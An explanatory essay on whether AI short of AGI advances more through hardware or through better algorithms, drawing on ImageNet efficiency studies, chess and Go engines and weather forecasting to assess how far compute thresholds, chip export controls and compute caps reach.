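# Whether AI Short of AGI Depends More on Hardware or on Software, and What This Means for Regulating Compute

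## The question, the terms and the argument

Compute-based governance is policy that acts on computing hardware to affect artificial intelligence (AI). A government may attach legal duties to every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It may also restrict who can buy advanced chips or limit how much computing a developer may use. These measures all rely on a link between computing and capability. If AI systems improve mainly because developers run more and faster chips, a government can control progress by controlling chips. But if they improve mainly because researchers find better methods, progress can continue on the chips people already own.

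The answer may depend on the kind of system. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made a long and mostly sympathetic case for governing AI through hardware. They still judged this approach best suited to risks from a small number of general models that take enormous amounts of computation, and they listed small specialized models among its gaps. That leaves open how far hardware policy can work for AI systems that are neither at the frontier nor close to matching people at everything.

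Regulators need to know whether AI short of AGI depends more on hardware or on software, because a rule based on computation may miss a small system that can do serious harm or burden a large one that is harmless. Such a rule also becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose a law covers models above 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 × 10^25, so a developer can reproduce it without coming under the law.

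### Narrow systems and general models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Sub-AGI AI is any AI that falls short of this, and it includes both narrow systems and general models. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting protein structures. A general model, usually a language model, can do many kinds. General models range in size from ones that run on a laptop to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Even a frontier model is sub-AGI AI as long as people outdo it at some kinds of intellectual work.

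An AI system's breadth and size vary separately. The European Commission generally expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a model specialized for transcription, weather forecasting or gaming stays outside the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models even above that level. The claim that narrower systems escape hardware policy is therefore different from the claim that smaller systems do, and a count of operations measures only size.

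### Counting operations

Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance would then be the car's speed.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model. For a language model, most of these operations have usually been in pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. There is no agreed standard for which operations to count. According to the same article, most published estimates count only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later refinements. The EU's AI Act, however, counts all the operations that go into improving the model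 before release.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time somebody runs it. A single request uses a tiny fraction of what training took, but the total across all requests is large. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. The small amount of compute per request matters more to a regulator than the large total, because anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it on modest hardware that is very hard for the regulator to find.

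For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple rule gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a neural network. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. To work out how each parameter should change, it performs about 4 more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

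6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

One of the Commission's examples fits the rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 6 times the product of those two numbers gives the same figure. Some newer models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only their active parameters go into the formula.

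One can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached. Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, that a training run achieves 30% of this, and that an hour on one chip costs $5.60. On those assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 5.9 million chip-hours, or 25 days on 10,000 chips, and costs roughly $33 million, a fairly ordinary expense for a large company but more than a private person could afford.

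### Putting software on the same scale

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that achieves the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. The definition deliberately includes data. A post in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI uses the term "software progress" instead, because most of the gain may come from better training data rather than from better algorithms in the strict sense.

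The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023 for improvements made after a model's main training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) applies it to training methods by taking two models that perform equally well and dividing the compute of the less efficient one by that of the more efficient one. If an old method needs 4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given test score and a new method needs 10^24, the gain is 4.

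Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by this gain. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model with the new method, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gets a result that would have required about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method. The first number is the actual compute and the second is the effective compute. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP of actual compute, so the model falls below it even though its effective compute is above it.

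The measure is rough. Developers seldom publish full details of their training, and Sanderson and colleagues note that their estimates cannot account for differences in training data between the two models. The same improvement may also appear as a gain of 4 on one test and 2 on another.

### Why hardware has no fixed share

There is no single correct figure for the percentage of AI progress due to hardware, because effective compute is a product, and a product can be divided between its factors in more than one way.

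Suppose a developer's training compute grows 10-fold over some years and its methods become 4 times as efficient, so effective compute grows from 1 unit to 40. Without the extra hardware, effective compute would have reached only 4, so hardware looks responsible for 36 of the 39 units gained, or 92%. Without the better methods, it would have reached 10, so software looks responsible for 30 of the 39, or 77%. The shares add up to 169% because most of the growth needed both and is counted twice.

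Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives shares that add up to 100%, here 62% for hardware and 38% for software. This works as long as the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. Some of the most important methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose gain grows with the amount of compute a developer has. Epoch AI's post describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

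With those figures, software's share of the growth in effective compute depends on whether the change of design or the extra compute is counted first, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. Moving from an LSTM at the smaller scale to a transformer at the larger one raises effective compute 780-fold (30 times the compute, multiplied by 26). If the change of design comes first, at the smaller scale, it multiplies effective compute by 6.3, and software accounts for 28% of the growth, measured in logarithms. If the extra compute comes first, the change of design multiplies effective compute by 26, and software accounts for 49%.

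"Hardware" is also a mixture, mainly of cheaper computation and higher spending. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 350 million-fold over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which is a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the same period. Nearly all the rest came from developers spending more to buy more chips. Hardware and software also affect each other, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute.

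A regulator does not need the percentage and would learn more by asking what would happen to a given kind of AI if its developers could get no more compute, or got it more slowly. Sanderson and colleagues asked this about language models and concluded that limits on hardware may slow progress but would not prevent every gain. Such limits could matter much more or much less for a narrow system.

### Why regulators chose compute

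Training a model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments had chosen to focus on compute.

Compute is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and the data centers that house such clusters can cover several football fields. It is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. While one developer uses a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds, but there is no such unit for the talent of a research team. Finally, very few firms supply compute. When the paper was written, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the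 most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center processors.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so a legal duty can apply before the model exists. Tests of a model's capabilities can't begin until there is a model to test.

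These are reasons to think that governments can control compute, not that compute is what makes AI dangerous. Whether compute also tracks capability closely enough is a separate question. The same authors thought it did for frontier models but doubted that it did elsewhere.

Governments and researchers have turned the idea into three kinds of policy.

- **Compute thresholds** attach duties, such as reporting and safety testing, to models above a given amount of training compute. The first came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The EU's AI Act now has a line at 10^25 FLOP and California's law one at 10^26.
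- **Chip export controls** restrict sales of advanced chips to particular countries. The United States imposed them on China in October 2022 and revised them a year later.
- **Caps** limit how much compute developers may use, in total or for some purpose. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share that AI companies spend on research into new capabilities, and use 15% as their example.

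Better software weakens these policies in different ways. A threshold doesn't itself limit training, since a developer above it may train as large a model as it likes once it has met its duties. Better software weakens a threshold by letting developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold specifies. Export controls and caps restrict the supply of compute, so they can affect experiments and inference as well as the final training run. Better software weakens these restrictions by letting a developer do more with the compute it has.

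### The argument

The case for expecting hardware policy to miss most AI short of AGI runs as follows.

1. Frontier capability needs very large training runs.
2. Narrower and smaller systems improve mainly through better algorithms.
3. Hardware policy reaches only very large training runs.
4. Hardware policy therefore leaves narrower and smaller systems uncovered.

The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Training it took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They concluded that regulating compute could not reliably cover the hardware needed to create or run a few copies of such a model, and that other policies would have to deal with such models.

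But AlphaFold 2 shows only that a narrow system can be small. Premise 2 is about how systems improve, and a small system may improve because of faster chips, just as a large one may improve because of better training methods. If a narrow field advances by using more compute each year, its models will eventually reach a fixed threshold, and a shortage of chips will slow the field in the meantime. Neither need happen if the field advances through better algorithms. For today's systems, the conclusion would follow from their small size and premise 3 alone. Premise 2 adds a reason to think these systems will stay beyond the reach of compute regulation as they improve.

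Premise 1 once looked like the safest premise. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported from Epoch AI's database that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, about half the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that most frontier AI laws assume more capable models come from larger pretraining runs, and that developers were turning to other methods. Anthropic has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some frontier models, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

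Premise 3 depends on how a government writes the policy. Executive Order 14110 set a second threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. Export controls affect anyone who needs the chips and do not mention training runs.

Supporters of hardware policy also have a reply that accepts much of the argument. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better methods. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets those with the most compute reach higher levels than before. On this model, the developers with the most compute find each new capability first and smaller developers follow. A compute threshold would then give a government early warning and some time to prepare, even though it would miss later models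 from smaller developers. The reply is weaker for narrow systems, because a specialized model may reach a dangerous ability before any frontier model does, leaving the government without that warning.

Existing evidence can settle some of these questions. Image recognition, chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein modeling test the claim that narrow systems gain mainly from algorithms, because researchers have tried to identify what caused the gains in each field. Language model training, the gains developers make after pretraining, and the 2026 models below California's compute threshold test whether frontier capability needs very large training runs. The American threshold for biology, the export controls on China, the EU's threshold and the proposed caps are the cases for judging how far hardware policy reaches.

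## Image recognition from 2012 to 2022

Premise 2 of the argument is that narrower systems improve mainly through better algorithms. Image recognition is a good first test because it was the first narrow task on which researchers carefully measured the software gains of modern neural networks. Two studies, published in 2020 and 2022, provide most of the evidence. Both found large gains from better methods, but the later one also found that compute and data mattered more as the field matured.

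### The ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. In the standard test, a system trains on about 1.28 million images and then sorts new ones into 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the system's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the right category is among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did so well on the test that it set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Training it took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, roughly a twenty-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

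In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later models needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. Faster chips don't change that count, so a fall in it reflects better methods. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of progress over several years because equal gains can differ in difficulty. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both add 5 points. Accuracy scores also don't show how much of an improvement came from extra computing.

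### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, used open-source versions of about 15 well-known models and did very little tuning. A model's total is the number of operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and by the number of passes through them. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both, so it cancels out:

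(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Models in between achieved their gains in different ways. GoogLeNet (2014) used about 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many training passes, for a 4.3-fold gain. More of ShuffleNet's 21-fold gain (2017) came from using fewer operations per image.

A 44-fold gain in seven years means the compute required halved every 16 months. Chips doubling in efficiency every two years, as in the original Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, so they would cut the hardware needed for AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of about 480.

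This comparison favors software partly because it leaves out spending. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers used more chips. Efficiency on ImageNet improved 25-fold up to 2018, which is about 20% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. They considered it speculative to combine the two figures, since the largest runs included game-playing systems and the 25-fold gain comes from image recognition. Still, the gain from software was much larger than the improvement in chips and much smaller than the growth in the compute developers used.

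The figure of 44 is also inexact. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Smoothing the schedule for adjusting the later models' parameters often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. But the method does not count AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, and Hernandez and Brown thought that such breakthroughs might be worth a factor of 100 or more. They repeated the analysis at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and found that the compute required fell at nearly the same pace, halving every 17 months.

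Researchers attributed the software gains in image recognition to ideas such as sparser network connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and a better match between the network's size and its task. Few of these ideas are specific to images. A narrow field can therefore benefit from software research done for other purposes, and a policy aimed only at that field would have little effect on those gains.

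The dollar cost fell even faster. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly through cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* puts the cost at about $5 by 2021 and notes that many applications have a performance ceiling. As the leading developers approach it, extra compute improves their results less and smaller developers catch up, which weakens the argument that watching the largest developers gives a government early warning.

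### A formula for 124 models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, worked from published results instead of retraining old models. They collected the accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images of 124 models and fitted a formula to them:

top-1 accuracy ≈ S(C) × S(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is effective compute, and D, which has the same form, is effective data. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet's, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%.

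The pace of software progress can be calculated from the two coefficients in C. Each year adds 0.159, and each doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, the doubling time averaged 8.95 months, the source of the widely used figure of nine months. They found no clear evidence that better methods had also reduced the number of training images needed.

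The 95% interval around the nine-month estimate runs from about 4 to 25 months. Over ten years, a doubling every 25.4 months (the slow end) multiplies effective compute by 26, slightly less than Moore's law would. The central estimate multiplies it by about 11,000, and the fast end, 3.55 months, by about 15 billion. The data are too thin to narrow this range much, because quite different values of the coefficients fit them almost equally well. The formula also assumes that the pace was constant.

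The estimate also depends on the target accuracy. Under the fitted formula, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 6.7 months for 80%, and every 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%. The last figure implies a 250,000-fold gain each year and is better understood as a sign that the formula becomes unreliable near the limit of what older methods could do at any scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the underlying ambiguity: the compute that new methods save at the old performance may differ from the compute that old methods would need to match the new performance.

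### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it, so that their results would not depend on which factor they counted first. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of counting the factors.

Suppose an old method with little compute gets 60% of images right. A new method alone would raise this to 70%, more compute alone to 66%, and both together to 84%.

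- If the method comes first, it adds 10 points and the compute then adds 14.
- If the compute comes first, it adds 6 points and the method then adds 18.

On average, the method adds 14 points and the compute adds 10, so the method accounts for 58% of the 24-point gain and the compute for 42%.

Algorithms, compute and data can be changed in six orders, whereas two factors can be changed in only two. Many of the steps involve combinations that nobody built, such as a 2012 method with 2022 compute, so their accuracy has to be estimated from the fitted formula. The shares for some well-known pairs of models were as follows.

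| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNeXt-101 (2016) | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ViT-e (2022) | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 (2016) | BiT-L (2019) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The share due to algorithms fell over time, from about two-thirds in the first few years after AlexNet to between a quarter and a third for progress from the models of 2015 and 2016 onward. Premise 2 therefore describes image recognition fairly well until about 2016 and poorly after that, even though the task was as narrow as before.

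### Later work on vision models

Research since then mostly supports the larger role for compute and data in the later years. The biggest design change after 2016 was the vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to images cut into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced it, reported that it matched ResNets, convolutional networks in the tradition of AlexNet, with a quarter to half of the compute. But that comparison may have overstated the advantage of the new design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) noted that the two families also differed in their training procedures, and presented an updated convolutional network that competed well with transformers.

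Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, made the comparison at much larger scale. They trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labeled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. Accuracy rose steadily with compute, and the best model reached 90.4% top-1 accuracy, about what vision transformers had achieved with similar compute. The best result for the same family of networks without the extra images was 86.8%. Smith and colleagues concluded that once a model has a sensible design, compute and data matter most.

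Many other claimed improvements have also shrunk when models were compared under equal conditions. For *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) used one standard procedure to train more than 45 models, most of them meant to be more efficient than the original vision transformer. On three of their four efficiency measures, the original still offered one of the best available trade-offs between efficiency and accuracy.

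These results are evidence that new architectures were not the main source of recent gains. They are weaker evidence about the role of software in general, because the convolutional networks that Smith and colleagues used dated from 2021 and benefited from years of better training methods.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still includes the nine-month estimate, with its original interval, among four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient. The four differ by more than a factor of ten.

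### Whether a pause on large runs would slow algorithms

Some readers of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper have concluded that a pause on the largest training runs would barely slow algorithmic progress. Researchers test new methods in many small runs, which the pause would not affect. If algorithms account for about half of progress, freezing the size of the largest runs would at most double the time needed to reach a given capability. On harder tasks, where algorithms seem to contribute more, the delay would be shorter.

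The point about small runs is plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a network from 1989 and cut its error rate by more than half without extra compute or data. But shares of past progress don't establish what effect a pause would have, because a Shapley share divides credit among factors and doesn't measure what one factor would have achieved without the other. In the example above, the new method gets 58% of the credit, but with compute frozen it would have delivered only 10 of the 24 points, or 42%.

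The numbers are also too uncertain to support the conclusion. If methods improved at the slowest rate in the interval, they improved no more than chips did, and restricting compute would have set the field back much more than the central estimate implies. The claim about harder tasks depends on the highest accuracy levels, where the formula is least reliable.

Progress in algorithms also depends partly on compute. EfficientNet came from an architecture search, in which computers try many candidate designs, and the 44-fold gain counts only the compute for the final training run, not the search. Some methods also need a lot of compute to work. When Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer no more compute than the 1989 network had used, it performed badly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress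 in language models. Whether a cap on compute would slow algorithmic research depends on how much compute the experiments need, which the ImageNet studies did not measure.

A pause on the largest training runs would not have affected image recognition. ViT-Huge/14, a leading vision transformer from 2020, took about 4 × 10^21 operations to train, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. That is 1/25 of the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and 1/2,500 of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Such a threshold would have missed the field even in the years when compute and data drove most of its progress, but a shortage of chips could have slowed it.

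## Chess, Go and weather forecasting

An image recognition system does most of its computing once, during training, whereas a chess engine or a traditional weather model does most of it in use. The engine searches for each move, and the forecasting center simulates the atmosphere several times a day. Chess and weather forecasting are both narrow tasks, so premise 2 implies that better algorithms account for most of the progress. According to the evidence, hardware contributed more than premise 2 implies, at least until neural networks arrived in weather forecasting in the 2020s.

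### How a chess engine turns computing into strength

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move with the best outcome against good play. The number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. If each player always had 10 possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean scoring a million. A faster computer lets the engine look further ahead or score each position more carefully.

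Elo ratings measure playing strength from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points higher, the formula predicts that player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a chess player an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, had a rating of about 2,850.

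*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, measured how much strength a chess engine loses on slower hardware. Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, played against copies of itself that could search half as many positions, then a quarter, and so on. In the rows below, the number of positions falls by a factor of 16 from one row to the next.

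| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The same program plays like a good club player at the bottom of the table and far better than any human at the top. Extra computing also brings diminishing returns. The first 16-fold increase added 899 points, and the last added 97.

Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so its training compute is practically zero in every row. Training compute does not measure strength gained from more computation at run time, which also matters for language models that improve when they compute for longer on each request. A training threshold would not distinguish Stockfish 8 playing at club level from Stockfish 8 playing at superhuman level. It would also not have covered Deep Blue, which used 480 special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second.

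### Swapping old and new

The effects of hardware and software are easier to separate in chess than in most fields, because old programs still run. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches. The first runs the old engine on old hardware and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on new hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to match it. The results can differ widely, because programmers design engines for the computers of their time. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware's computing power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's computing power to match it.

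In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor searched about 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware had become roughly 8 times as fast. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. It gained 189 Elo points from the eightfold increase in speed. An independent rating list put the two versions 379 points apart, so hippke concluded that hardware explained 50% of the progress. Stockfish's own tests, which tend to exaggerate differences, put the gap at 631 points, which would make hardware's share 30%.

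The 50% figure is probably too high. The 379 points are the gap between the two programs on equal hardware, so they measure the software gain alone, and the gain from faster chips comes on top. That makes hardware's share

189 ÷ (189 + 379) = 33%.

Counting in doublings of compute gives a similar answer. Hardware supplied three doublings (8-fold) and software the equivalent of five (32-fold), so hardware's share was 3/8, or 38%.

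These figures come from games of 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give different ones. Some of the software gain also came from computing done in training rather than from better code, because Stockfish began using a neural network to score positions in version 12.

The reverse comparison runs new software on old machines. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. The 2021 post on chess scalings used better measurements of old processors and revised the date to 1997. Engines written for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so the newer software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

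### Five fields and one regression

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a conclusion much more favorable to hardware. They collected decades of data on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein structure prediction and oil exploration, and fitted a straight line in each field:

performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

The coefficient b is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They treated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, as the share due to computing power.

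| Field | Change with 10 times the computing | Share of variation | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | +242 Elo | 88% | 31 |
| Go | +246 Elo | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecast, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Temperature forecast, 7 days ahead | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 18 |
| Protein structure prediction | +6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | +43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% | 33 |

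The protein result is based on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing they used. The oil result covers one company, and Thompson and colleagues obtained it after removing a downward trend over time as the easier wells ran out.

A high R² does not show that hardware caused the improvement. Algorithms improved over the same decades as computing power, so in a regression on computing power alone, the estimated effect of computing power includes the effects of anything else that rose alongside it. In chess, computing power was also measured by positions searched per second, which rises when programmers write faster code.

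Thompson and colleagues also use evidence from outside the regression to argue that computing power caused the improvement. The US weather agency NOAA tests whether a forecast improves when it runs for longer, and uses the results to justify buying bigger computers. Organizations in all five fields also spent more and more on computing, which would make little sense if it didn't help. This is good evidence that computing power improves performance, but it doesn't establish that computing power accounts for 88% or 94% of the improvement. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

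For chess, the regression result can be roughly checked against a separate figure: Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points. Computing power in chess grew 38% a year, which at that rate would add about 28 points a year. Chess programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, so hardware would account for about three-quarters of the progress. That is less than 88% but about twice the share in the Stockfish comparison. The period may explain part of the difference. Thompson and colleagues' data start in 1957, when computers were so slow that extra speed improved play a great deal, whereas it helped less on the machines that ran Stockfish 3 and 13.

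### An estimate with more credit for software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, roughly half of that from hardware.

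Where possible, Grace looked for cases in which only one factor changed. On equal hardware, a later version of the engine Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the version that led the field in 2006. When a Swedish rating list moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, the average program gained 120 points. Grace called the data very noisy, and some of the examples came from people who had chosen them to illustrate fast progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which summarizes the work, gives the overall estimate "with low confidence".

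Grace also described an earlier version of the problem with the regressions. Two chess researchers noticed that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra move of depth that faster hardware allowed, and they attributed the whole gain to the extra depth. Grace objected that this would leave roughly no software progress in 11 years, which seemed implausible.

The findings of Grace and of Thompson and colleagues can both be right because they measure different things. Grace tried to isolate how much software improved performance on a given machine. Thompson and colleagues measured how closely performance followed computing power when programmers could adapt their software to each new machine. If an algorithm only helps on a fast computer, its benefits count as software progress in Grace's approach but can count as hardware progress in Thompson and colleagues'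 regression.

Around 2006, Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a new algorithm that chooses moves by playing out many simulated games. It let programs use almost any amount of extra computing. In tests that Grace cites, doubling the number of simulated games added about 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank as the number of games grew. Go is also the field where the two estimates agree, at about half each for hardware and software.

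The record in these games is evidence against Premise 2. Hardware accounts for about a third of the gain even in the Stockfish comparison, which is the least favorable to it, and it probably accounts for more than half over the longer history of chess.

### Weather forecasting before and after neural networks

A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations from physics to calculate how conditions in each box will change. Halving the length, width and height of each box means using 8 times as many boxes. Forecasters also run the simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the outcome is, which can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100. Thompson and colleagues report that NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F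 in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

Better science also improved weather forecasts, and its effect is hard to separate from that of computing. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found that the error of climate models, which work in a similar way to weather models, had fallen 13.5% for each doubling of compute since 1995. They treat that figure as the combined effect of computing and scientific development.

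Around 2022, neural networks began to replace much of the simulation. A learned weather model trains on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. It then predicts the next step from its own output, and repeats this until the forecast covers 10 or 15 days. Colfescu and colleagues report that several such models match or beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on a standard five-day test.

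Learned weather models need far less computing per forecast than physics models. ECMWF's physics model takes about 30 minutes on 128 nodes of a supercomputer to produce a ten-day forecast, according to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026). GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, produced a 15-day forecast in about four minutes on a single chip, though on a coarser grid. ECMWF put its own learned model into daily use in February 2025 and said it used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics model (ECMWF, 2025). NOAA followed in December with a learned ensemble of 31 parallel forecasts, which needs 9% of the computing of its physics counterpart and is about as accurate, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

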